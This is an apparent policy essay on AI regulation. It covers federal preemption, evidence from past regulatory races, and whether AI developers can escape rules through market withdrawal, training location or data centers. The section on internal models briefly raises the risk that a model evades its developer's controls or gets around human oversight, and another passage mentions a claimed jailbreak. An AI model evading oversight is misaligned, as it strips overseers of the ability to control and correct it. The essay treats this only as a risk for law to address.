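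Senators from both parties were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By September the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, according to Gold (2026) in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president who still opposed regulation.

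On October 7 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles for governing frontier AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write safety standards for the most advanced models. Developers could not release a model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Government and outside experts would keep testing models, and developers would have to report serious failures.

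None of the six principles is about state laws. Two days later Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, responded for the Cato Institute that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it preempted state rules. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework has no bill text yet and that an aide said the penalties were still open to discussion. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was drafting a separate bill without Cantwell. Cruz, who chairs the committee, still wanted a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws."

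Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027, which could make Cantwell the committee's chair again. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the elections won't end the patchwork but could lead to a federal standard. Any bill will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### One national rule, and the gap it could leave

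Frazier told a House subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly wants Congress to govern AI that operates across state lines. Their case is strongest for rules about training. Developers train one model for the whole country, so one government's training rule will in effect be national. In practice, that rule will come either from the legislature of a large, strict state or from Congress, which every American voter helps elect. Congress can also weigh costs and benefits across the country, and companies would have only one law to read.

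This is a good argument for a national rule, but a moratorium doesn't create such a rule. The 2025 proposal would have restricted state AI laws for ten years without setting a federal standard. Congress might have intended to set one later, but the moratorium would have made that less likely. AI companies ask for federal legislation partly because of state laws, and if they no longer had to worry about those laws, they would have less reason to accept a federal one.

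Congress has sometimes deliberately removed state rules without writing new ones. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group that criticized the moratorium, points to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which overrode state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services." Removing those laws made sense if competition would keep fares down, and federal aircraft safety rules still applied. Competition gives AI developers much less reason to prevent a cyberattack whose victims are not their customers.

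A bill with good rules can also leave a gap if it bars more state law than it replaces. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework for advanced AI proposed so far, but thought that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. If Congress forbids all state laws on AI development but regulates only catastrophic risks from the largest companies, nobody can regulate the other risks or the smaller developers. The act's three-year limit would only shorten the time that gap lasts.

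Blackburn's approach would override only the state laws that conflict with federal ones. That avoids most of this problem, because states could still act where Congress had not. But it would do little about rules that repeat each other, so companies would still have much of the paperwork they complain about.

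## What happened to standards in earlier regulatory races

Legislators who write AI rules hear that strict ones will drive companies away, and they have few ways to check. Legislators regulating older industries had the same problem. In 2008 Barney Frank, a congressman who later helped draft the Dodd-Frank Act, told a conference that businesses were effective at fighting new rules by saying the cost would force them to move. The economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux recalls in *Antitrust Regulation* that she asked whether he and his colleagues had any way to assess such threats, and he replied that they needed the scholars in the room to help.

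In *Regulatory Races* (2016), Lamoreaux and the sociologist Bruce Carruthers then surveyed the research on labor, the environment, company law, and banking and finance. They reasoned that a race requires firms to move in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules with those moves in mind. They concluded that both conditions rarely hold. More often, politics inside each jurisdiction produces rules that differ from place to place, much as Tiebout's towns differ in their schools and taxes. Where rules did become more alike, it was usually because governments had agreed on a common standard or copied one another.

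That conclusion covers the four fields together, but the studies within each field are less uniform. The first condition may also be too demanding, because a government can loosen its rules when it wrongly believes firms will leave.

Firms do sometimes choose a location for its laws. In *Laws of Attraction*, Rao, Yue and Ingram (2011) studied Walmart's proposals for new stores in 3,179 towns and other places within 25 miles of a border between a state with a "right-to-work" law and a state without one. These laws let employees of unionized firms avoid joining the union or paying dues. Walmart was more likely to propose a store on the right-to-work side, and more likely to open it there despite protests. Few unions had tried to organize Walmart's workers, so Rao and colleagues think the company took the law as a sign that local politicians would side with business. About 23 percent of right-to-work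 states had some local limits on store size, compared with 56 percent of other states.

This is regulatory arbitrage, but the study follows a company and doesn't show that any state changed its law in response. Congress had allowed right-to-work laws since 1947, and by 2011 only 22 states had them. If firms like Walmart were pressing the remaining states to adopt these laws, most had resisted for more than sixty years.

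### Company charters

New Jersey's sale of lax charters is the most famous regulatory race, and Lamoreaux now considers it "to say the least, overstated." She once accepted the usual view that the states could not control the period's giant companies, but she came to think that historians had relied too much on a few northeastern states, which had given up enforcing antitrust law by the early twentieth century. Western states enforced it more eagerly, especially on the plains, where farmers had more political power, and some states increased their enforcement. So looser charter law did not lead to a general loosening of the states' other controls on big business.

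The argument about modern charters is mostly about shareholders, and Romano reads the evidence as showing that competition has made them better off. Researchers have reported that Delaware companies have higher market values than similar companies elsewhere, and that share prices rise when a company announces a move to Delaware.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law*, reexamined these studies and argued that they don't support Romano's conclusion. The difference in value appeared in some years but not others. Companies also choose Delaware for their own reasons, so a company already doing well might move there and make Delaware law look good. Share prices can rise around a move because managers schedule the shareholder vote at a favorable time, or because investors expect a takeover.

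Their other objection is that competition could leave shareholders worse off even if Delaware law did raise a company's value. If each state's law were scored from 0 to 10 for how well it serves shareholders, Delaware might score 5 and every other state 4, when all of them would have scored 7 without competition. Delaware companies would then be worth more than the rest, even though competition had made the law worse for shareholders in every state. Comparing states can't reveal this loss because every state is in the market for charters.

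Bebchuk and colleagues expect competition to do the most damage where managers and shareholders want different things. Hostile takeovers are their main example, because shareholders may get a good price but managers may lose their jobs. They cite evidence that states with more laws against takeovers did better at keeping and attracting companies.

Eldar and Magnolfi (2020), in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They modeled where companies chose to incorporate from 1995 to 2013, allowing for companies' tendency to stay where they are. Most firms disliked laws that protected managers, including anti-takeover laws. Nevada, which protects managers strongly, had won a sizable share of the market, mainly among small firms. Eldar and Magnolfi estimate that Delaware would lose significant business and revenue if it adopted such laws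 too.

Their results look more like sorting than a race, with different states serving different kinds of company. But the model shows what companies choose, and managers have a large say in that choice, so we can't infer from it whether the shareholders of Nevada's small firms are content. The data also end a decade before the recent departures from Delaware. In March 2025, after several well-known companies had left or threatened to, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder. This looks like a state loosening its law to keep business, though it's too early to say what it has cost investors.

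Letting companies choose where to incorporate doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make one jurisdiction dominant, as Delaware is in the United States. Romano notes that other federal systems, such as Canada and the EU, also have markets for company law, but no single jurisdiction dominates them in the same way.

### Pollution enforcement in American states

Congress sets many pollution limits that the states then enforce. A state that wants to please industry can inspect less often without changing the law. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, asked whether states did this in response to one another. He compared each state's yearly enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000 with that of the states it competed with for investment.

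States' efforts could move together because states are copying good practice, so that pattern alone doesn't show a race to the bottom. In a race to the bottom, a state can be expected to respond when its competitors do less than it does, but not when they do more. If a state carries out 100 inspections a year and its competitors carry out 80, it would cut back, perhaps to 90. If they carry out 120, it would stay at 100, since it already has the advantage. A state that goes to 90 in the first case and 110 in the second is following its competitors up as well as down, which isn't a race to the bottom.

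Konisky found clear evidence that states responded to one another, but not in this lopsided way. The political science site Good Authority took the result as a reason to doubt fears of a race. Konisky's doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, reports that competition led some states to weaken their enforcement and others to strengthen it. It also identifies factors that made particular states more prone to weakening theirs, so some states may have been in a race even though the overall pattern didn't show one. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, which draws on a survey of state environmental managers, shows that they were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry.

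Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined a longer record, covering 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on air pollution and surface mining, and found the lopsided pattern that the earlier study had not. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents, perhaps because federal agencies then supervised the states less closely. The two studies overlap only on air pollution, so their results may differ because of the extra years, the different industries or both. The mining result is surprising if one expects races only where firms can easily leave, because coal deposits can't move, although a mining company can choose where to dig next.

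We can't tell from either study how much dirtier the air or water became. Inspections might fall because factories are complying better, and a small cut in inspections may do little harm. We also can't tell whether citizens would have paid for more enforcement, which distinguishes a race to the bottom from a race to laxity.

Many states have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which bar their environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than the federal minimum. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, used differences in when states adopted these laws, and how broadly they wrote them, to test why they spread. He found that economic competition between states was part of the reason. Regulatory chill usually leaves no record, but these laws make it explicit. Some legislators, however, may have disliked regulation and would have voted for the laws even without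 competition from other states.

Fredriksson and Millimet, who studied California's influence using state data on pollution-control costs from 1977 to 1994, also examined how states responded to their neighbors in general. They found that costs in neighboring states moved together and that strict neighbors had more influence than lax ones, the opposite of what a race to the bottom predicts. But they measured what companies spent, which depends on a state's industries as well as its rules, while Konisky measured what officials did. A state might copy its neighbor's strict standards and still send out fewer inspectors.

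In *Regulatory Races Revisited*, Choudhury and Roy tried to test every industry at once, using software to count restrictions in the text of state and federal rules. In their preliminary results for 45 states, a 1 percent increase in neighbors' restrictions was associated with a 0.03 percent decrease in a state's own. The margin of error was about half a percent either way, so states might be imitating their neighbors, resisting them or ignoring them. Their figures for federal rules show neighboring states moving closely together, but these figures weight each rule by the industries a state had in 1990, so two neighboring farm states would move together whenever the federal government wrote a new farm rule, even if neither state government did anything.

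### European environmental law

European countries traded more freely with one another after 1970, which makes Europe a good place to test whether trade weakens environmental rules. The political scientists Katharina Holzinger and Christoph Knill and their colleagues compared 40 environmental policies in 24 industrialized countries, most of them European, between 1970 and 2000. The policies grew much more alike and, on the whole, stricter. International agreements, especially EU law, explained much of the change, as did communication between governments, whose officials met regularly and borrowed one another's ideas. Competition for trade seemed to have no effect.

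This is evidence against a general collapse of standards but, like falling pollution, it does little to rule out political drag. Trade grew in the same decades as incomes and public concern about pollution, so we can't tell from the study what would have happened in these countries without those pressures.

Golub's research on the EU is a more direct test of the limits of Vogel's argument. He found that EU countries tended to harmonize product rules upward, while their common rules on processes settled near the level that the least willing countries would accept. Vogel's argument predicts this result, because a country with strict factory rules could not use access to its market as leverage and needed the consent of countries with weaker rules.

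Golub's result and the general rise that Holzinger and Knill observed can both be true. For example, three countries might have limits on factory smoke with strictness levels of 3, 5 and 7. If they agree on a minimum of 4, the laxest country moves up slightly, the other two stay where they are, and the average rises from 5 to 5.3. The rules are then stricter on average than they were ten years earlier, even though the common minimum is a weak compromise compared with what the strictest country wanted.

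### Cars, data and beef

California's large market helped spread car exhaust limits to other American states, and Perkins and Neumayer looked for the same effect between countries. They found that developing countries exporting more cars and parts to strict markets tended to have stricter emission rules at home, as did those with more investment from carmakers based in strict countries. Vogel would predict this pattern, but it could also arise if governments hoping to build an export industry tightened their rules first and won foreign customers later.

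Something similar may happen even with rules about how companies operate. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* cites Prakash and Potoski, who argue that ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment, spreads to countries whose main export markets have already adopted it. Certification lets customers identify good environmental management, which they can't see in the finished product, so a process standard can put some of the same pressure on exporters as a product standard.

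Princen compared two EU rules that put pressure on the United States and Canada. The 1995 data protection directive restricted sending Europeans' personal data to countries without adequate protection. In 2000 Canada passed a privacy law for businesses, and the United States set up a program that let companies promise to follow European-style principles. Neither country copied the other rule, a ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones.

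Both rules came from a large, rich market, so market size can't explain the difference. Princen pointed out that changing farming practices at home would have been expensive. Ranchers could also raise some cattle without hormones for Europe and treat the rest as before. In 1998 the World Trade Organization ruled against the hormone ban, which gave the two governments another reason to hold out. Data was harder to separate by market, and far more companies needed to send it across the Atlantic. Canada changed its law, but the United States kept the data flowing without passing a general privacy law. Two cases can't show how much each factor mattered.

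### Workers' rights

Labor standards provide the most direct disagreement in the research. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, asked whether developing countries weakened workers' rights when other countries did. They used yearly scores for 148 countries from 1985 to 2002, based on 37 kinds of violation, such as banning strikes or preventing workers from forming a union. In simplified form, they estimated

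workers' rights at home = *ρ* × average workers' rights abroad + other influences

where the average gives more weight to countries with larger economies. If *ρ* is above zero, countries move together, which they must do if there is a race. When rights elsewhere fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), a country's own score fell by 3.8 percent.

The effect appeared mainly in how well countries respected workers' rights in practice, and much less in their laws. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that governments may pass good laws to look respectable and then attract investors by ignoring violations. The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), covers 135 countries and reports that competition was strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak. This is some of the systematic evidence Porter lacked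 when he described such countries as stuck at the bottom.

A positive *ρ* could also mean that countries improve together, for example because workers see better conditions abroad and demand the same. Davies and Vadlamannati infer a downward race because average scores fell over the period. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, thought this inference premature. They looked only at cases where workers' rights in a country's competitors had worsened from one year to the next, and tested whether the country followed.

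They also identified competitors more carefully, by comparing what countries exported and how much. An earlier study had sorted exports into ten broad categories, one of which included both cork products and steel, so a country that made bottle corks might have counted as a rival of a steel producer. Volume matters because a small clothing exporter like Cambodia has more reason to watch China than the reverse.

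Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no race in either of their two samples, which covered 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. A race would have produced a clearly positive estimate. In their main models, the estimate was 0.004 (standard error 0.025) for the first sample and −0.025 (standard error 0.060) for the second, and neither can be distinguished from zero. Most of their alternative models produced similar results, though one that used ten broad categories gave weak support for a race.

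Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also looked for regulatory chill, which Esty and Geradin had said nobody could prove. A government that holds back from improving workers' rights for fear of competitors should feel freer to improve them once those competitors have done so. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no sign of this, but their test may miss a chill that takes several years to lift, or one that lifts only after nearly all of a country's competitors have moved.

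Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for foreign investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied competition between exporters and say their result may not extend to other kinds of competition. Export competition now looks like a poor explanation for the deterioration of workers' rights in many countries, but competition for investment remains a plausible one.

Messerschmidt and Janz (2020), in *Unravelling the 'race to the bottom' argument*, argue that foreign investment leads governments to improve only labor rights that carry no direct costs. An overall score could hide this, because a country might improve these rights while neglecting more expensive ones.

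### The race to the middle

Rules may also converge without becoming much stricter or looser. In *The Race to the Middle*, Magnuson (2020) argues that American states often gain more from adopting laws similar to other states' than from adopting unusual ones. A state that adopts a widely used law can see how it has worked elsewhere. Companies already know what such a law requires, and they can deal with several states at once if the rules are compatible. The state is also less likely to provoke Congress into taking over.

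The studies of enforcement contain some hint of convergence on the middle. A state that follows its competitors both up and down moves toward the average each time. This is one way to read Konisky's earlier result, and it fits Carruthers and Lamoreaux's observation that rules often become alike through imitation. However, Magnuson's case is mostly theoretical, and such convergence can be hard to distinguish from ordinary copying of a good idea.

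Magnuson finds the race to the middle reassuring in some ways, because it restrains both extremes and reduces conflict between laws. But a mediocre rule can displace a better one only because more states have it. States that copy one another also run fewer of the experiments Brandeis hoped for, and people have less to gain by moving if every state has the same law.

### Which features go with which direction

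| Field | Direction | Can firms escape the rule? | Product or process | Law or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company charters, 1890s | Laxer | Very easily | Neither | Law |
| Company charters, recent decades | Mixed | Very easily | Neither | Law |
| State pollution enforcement | Mixed to 2000, downward pressure in the longer record | With difficulty | Process | Enforcement |
| "No More Stringent" laws | Held at the federal level | With difficulty | Mostly process | Law |
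| European environmental policy, 1970–2000 | Stricter | With difficulty | Both | Law |
| Car exhaust limits | Stricter | Not if they want to sell there | Product | Law |
| Response abroad to EU data rules | Stricter, unevenly | Not if they need the data | Neither | Law |
| Response abroad to the EU beef ban | No change | By supplying Europe separately | Both, in part | Law |
| Labor rights in practice | Weaker in many countries, cause disputed | Depends on the industry | Process | Enforcement |

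Mobility predicts the direction of standards less well than the simple theory suggests. Nothing in the table moves more easily than a company charter, yet researchers still disagree about whether the law has become worse for shareholders. Mines can hardly move at all, yet the longer study of them found that states responded to one another as a race would predict. Officials may be reacting more to what firms say, or to their own fears, than to how easily firms could actually leave.

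The distinction between products and processes explains the record better. None of the product rules in the table became laxer, and the signs of downward pressure outside company law come from process rules. But European countries also tightened many process rules. They could bind one another through EU law, so they didn't have to depend on exporters to spread the stricter rule.

Enforcement may matter just as much. A legislature has to repeal a law in public, but an agency can quietly send out fewer inspectors and reverse course later if a firm leaves anyway. In Davies and Vadlamannati's data, a country's score for its labor laws correlated at only 0.20 with its score for respecting them, so good laws were a poor guide to how workers fared. The studies that measured enforcement all dealt with process rules, and there are too few fields to separate the two explanations.

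The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 suggests that weak enforcement can undermine product rules too. A carmaker could choose which EU country's authority to ask for approval to sell a model throughout the EU. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars in Europe with software that cheated on emissions tests, and American rather than European regulators forced the company to admit it. A race to the bottom in AI regulation could therefore show up in the number of investigations and fines as well as in the laws.

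## Whether AI developers can escape strict rules by moving

Officials who regulated older industries often feared that firms would leave, though few firms could afford to. For an AI developer, the cost of leaving depends on why a rule applies to it. A rule may apply because the developer offers a model to local users, because of how it builds the model, because its computers are in the territory, or because it is chartered there. One company can meet these conditions in different places. OpenAI, for example, has users in France, researchers in San Francisco, computers in Texas and a charter from Delaware.

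| What triggers the rule | Example | How a developer gets out | What that costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local users | The EU's AI Act | Withdraw the product or launch it later | The revenue from that market |
| How the developer builds the model | Limits on copying books to train it | Train somewhere else, unless the rule is also a condition of sale | Little if only the computing moves, a lot if the researchers must move too |
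| Computing facilities | A county's limits on noise and power use | Build or rent elsewhere | Little before construction, billions of dollars for the owner afterward |
| Charter | Delaware's company law | File papers in another state | Almost nothing, unless a charity controls the company |

### Rules that follow the users

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies when their system's output is used in the EU. If an American firm's software ranks applicants for a job in Paris, the firm has to comply even if the software runs in Ohio, and moving to Singapore would not change that.

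The main way for a developer to escape the EU's AI Act is to give up European customers. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the EU could enforce them from August 2, 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. A developer with no offices or money in Europe might refuse to pay, but a large one with many European customers would have much more to lose by refusing.

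### Withdrawals, delays and threats to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave if it could not comply. Abiri cites the threat as part of the industry's case against regulation. Within days Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it has stayed.

Companies have more often held back a single product. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Google postponed its chatbot Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) describes a similar pause by Meta, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had left Europe out of the launch of its video generator, Sora. Most of the well-known cases ended within a year.

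| Product | What the company did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI blocked Italian users in March 2023 after the privacy regulator's order | Returned after four weeks, with an age check and more privacy information |
| Bard | Google postponed the EU launch in 2023 | Launched in July 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic left the EU out when it launched the model on its website in March 2024 | Launched 71 days later |
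| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused its EU launch in June 2024 | A text-only version launched in March 2025 |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | OpenAI left out the EU in September 2024 | Launched about a month later |
| Sora | OpenAI left out the EU and the UK in December 2024 | Launched at the end of February 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple kept it off EU iPhones in 2024 | Launched in April 2025 |
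| Siri AI | Apple announced in June 2026 that EU iPhones and iPads would not get it | Still absent in early November 2026 |

A list of famous cases may exaggerate how often this happens. The best count comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta's rate was the highest, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

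GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and 9 to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing languages. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where a company had trained on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But their data cover only ten months of its duties for general-purpose models, and none of the period in which the EU can enforce them. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*, reported the same caution. (The GDPR is the EU's data protection law.)

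These attributions rest on public sources, often the companies' own statements. A company has reason to blame regulators for a product that isn't ready, and CEPA reports that many European policymakers think companies delay launches to make a political point. But a company without such motives might still sensibly wait. Suppose a product would earn $500 million a year in the EU. A 71-day delay would cost about $97 million in revenue. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue, or $800 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. If an immediate launch carried more than about a 12 percent chance of that fine, waiting would be cheaper.

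The EU and the UK have very similar data protection laws, yet in 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU while planning to release them in the UK. Xataka On quotes a Meta representative's complaint that European regulators "take much longer to interpret existing laws" than others do. GovAI likewise points to slower guidance and more aggressive enforcement in the EU. A government that wants earlier launches may therefore not need to weaken its law. It could answer companies' questions sooner without harming the public. It could also quietly enforce the law less, which might do the public considerable harm.

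The delayed European Union rollout of Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, is the hardest current case. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. According to *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026), Apple said it would have had to give rival assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the European Commission rejected its plan to phase in a solution over 18 months. The Commission's spokesman said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, which was "not an option."

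According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Europeans can still get Siri AI on Macs and on the Vision Pro headset. The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the Digital Markets Act but not the Mac's, so Apple withheld the product only where the duty applies. This suggests that the rule affected Apple's decision, but it does not show that Apple had no other choice. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls Apple's explanation a pretext, arguing that Apple could have left out some features and that the assistant probably wasn't finished. The EU has also ordered Google to give rival AI agents broader access to Android by July 2027, according to CNN's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026). Apple still sells iPhones in Europe, and nobody seems to expect it to stop.

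The most drastic withdrawal of 2026 resulted from a US government order, not from European rules. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) recounts that the government ordered Anthropic to take its models Fable 5 and Mythos offline worldwide, three days after Fable 5's release, because of a claimed jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). Anthropic has since released newer versions. Europeans lost access because the developer's home government used a power that no foreign regulator has over an American company.

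### One model, several products

AI developers can decide for each layer of a product whether to offer one version everywhere or several. A second frontier model just for Europe would cost far too much, but blocking a feature or adding a warning for European users costs very little. Anthropic, for example, held back the Claude 3 Opus website in the EU but gave European software developers access to the same model on the same day as American developers.

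A rule about what users see will probably change the product only where the rule applies, but a rule about the model itself is more likely to spread. If the EU requires a developer to test a model's ability to help hackers, the developer doesn't need to repeat the test for American users, and any flaw it fixes in the model is fixed for everyone. This would be a de facto Brussels effect.

Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They argue that it depends on companies being willing to adopt the foreign rule and on other governments not pushing back, and Meta and Apple have delayed products instead. That seems right for features and interfaces. The delays are weaker evidence about testing rules, because most of them concerned personal data.

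### Where developers copy their training data

Copyright law may be the easiest of the rules on building models to escape. Training a model involves copying text and images, much of it under copyright, and the law generally applies where the copying happens. A developer could therefore rent computers in a country with permissive law, train there and bring back the finished model.

Japan and Singapore both let AI developers copy copyrighted works for data analysis. Japan has allowed this since 2019, including for commercial purposes, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy the works and the copying doesn't unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore's 2021 law permits copying for "computational data analysis" if the developer has lawful access to the work, and contracts cannot override that permission. The EU also permits commercial data mining, but it lets owners opt out by reserving their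 rights, a general right of refusal that owners don't have in Japan or Singapore.

Much of the harm from a permissive copyright exception falls outside the country that adopts it. A developer in Tokyo can copy French novels as well as Japanese ones, and the French novelists can't vote in Japan. The exception may therefore be too broad, just as a state's pollution rules may be too lax when the pollution drifts into other states.

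The EU ties its copyright rules to the sale of a model to try to stop developers from avoiding them by moving. The European Commission's *Recital 106*, part of the AI Act's preamble, states that any company placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. The fuller text, quoted by the law firm Freshfields, explains that no developer should gain an advantage in the EU "by applying lower copyright standards." The United States tried something similar when it barred Mexican tuna because of how the fleet caught it.

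A developer that trains one model for the world would then have to respect European opt-outs in all its training data or give up the European market. But the legal basis for this is weak, because a recital helps courts interpret a law and doesn't create a duty by itself. The Act's binding text requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not ordinarily cover copies made in Japan. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) calls this gap the crux of the dispute. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital's foreign reach covers the copyright policy but not the Act's separate duty to publish a summary of the training data.

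Enforcement is also difficult, because EU officials can't easily examine what a company copied in Singapore. According to *Recital 108*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the EU's AI Office is to check that a developer has a policy and a summary, without a "work-by-work assessment" of the data.

A British copyright case shows how developers might escape a rule that is not tied to sale. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for training an image generator on Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim, which concerned training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy, because the model did not store the photographs. If that reasoning survives on appeal, a company can train such a model abroad and offer it to British users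 without the model counting as an infringing copy under British law.

However, there is little sign that leading developers have moved their training to Japan or Singapore for this purpose. Most still train in the United States, where courts are deciding case by case whether such copying is legal. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, after a judge ruled that training on books could be lawful but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Developers may consider American law permissive enough, or they may care more about power, chips and staff, but either way, being able to escape a rule easily has not been enough to make most of them move.

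### Models that stay inside the company

A government that regulates by controlling access to its market has no product to ban if a developer never sells the model. Companies can use their strongest models to write software or do research long before release, and some of the risks begin then. Someone might steal the model, or the model might evade its developer's controls. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected organizations because of what it called unprecedented cybersecurity risks, according to CEPS.

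The EU AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It does cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, but most leading developers do their internal work in California. The EU could in principle require safe internal practices as a condition of selling any model in Europe, much as it does with copyright, but this would work only on companies with something to sell there.

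California is better placed because the researchers are there. Its 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

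SB 53 does not require permission to train a model or use it internally, and it sets no limit on how dangerous such a model may be. A stricter version would give developers more reason to leave. To be sure of escaping it, a company might have to move its research staff and perhaps also give up its business in California. For a firm whose main asset is a few hundred researchers who can easily find jobs at nearby companies, that would cost much more than the reports SB 53 requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments broadly agree on how to regulate frontier AI but disagree on definitions and scope. Whether a rule first applies at training, internal use or release is one of those details, and it affects which governments can enforce the rule.

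### Models that anyone can download

Swire points out that a strict product standard weakens when people can get the product elsewhere. This applies especially to AI models. A state can enforce a car standard by refusing to register banned cars, but people don't register the models they download. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model and remove many of its safeguards.

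In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download the company's model weights from other sites. Meta's licenses for some of its multimodal models, starting with Llama 3.2, don't permit people and companies based in the EU to use them. Those terms probably deter companies with lawyers, such as banks, but they won't stop criminals from using the models.

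The EU can still regulate anyone who uses the model openly. The AI Act applies to a Spanish hospital that runs a Chinese model, whatever the Chinese developer does. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not high-risk ones. Regulating users addresses most of the harm from careless hiring or medical software, since a business has to use the software openly. It does much less about cyberattacks and weapons, where the user is hiding anyway.

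CEPS estimates that open models match closed frontier models after about six months. If that is right, a country that imposes strict safeguards only on closed models delays access to a dangerous ability by about that long. The delay is useful if defenders use it to fix weaknesses. After that, safety depends on the rules where developers publish weights, and a strict country cannot easily make up for a lax one.

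### Data centers

The computers are often in a third place. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity and a good network connection, so a company choosing a site can get governments to compete for its data center. More than 30 US states exempt data centers from some sales taxes. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them, gave up nearly $1 billion in tax revenue in the 2023 fiscal year.

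Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the data center investment that received the exemption would not have come to the state without it. The economist Timothy Bartik, reviewing business incentives in general, concluded that they change between 2 and 25 percent of location decisions. Data centers may be that much more mobile than other businesses, because they need few workers and their customers don't care where they are. But in Oates and Schwab's model, a state attracts capital mainly for the wages it brings, which is a weak reason to subsidize a building with few employees. Property tax revenue can make the subsidy more worthwhile. Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, gets a large share of its revenue from taxing data center equipment.

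Some places have begun to refuse new data centers. St. Charles, Missouri, banned them for a year in August 2025 after residents objected to a proposed site, and counties in Georgia and Indiana have also paused approvals. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and started again on a limited basis in 2022. During the pause, developers built heavily just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. This is one of the clearest cases of relocation in the industry, and it resulted from a limit on land and power use.

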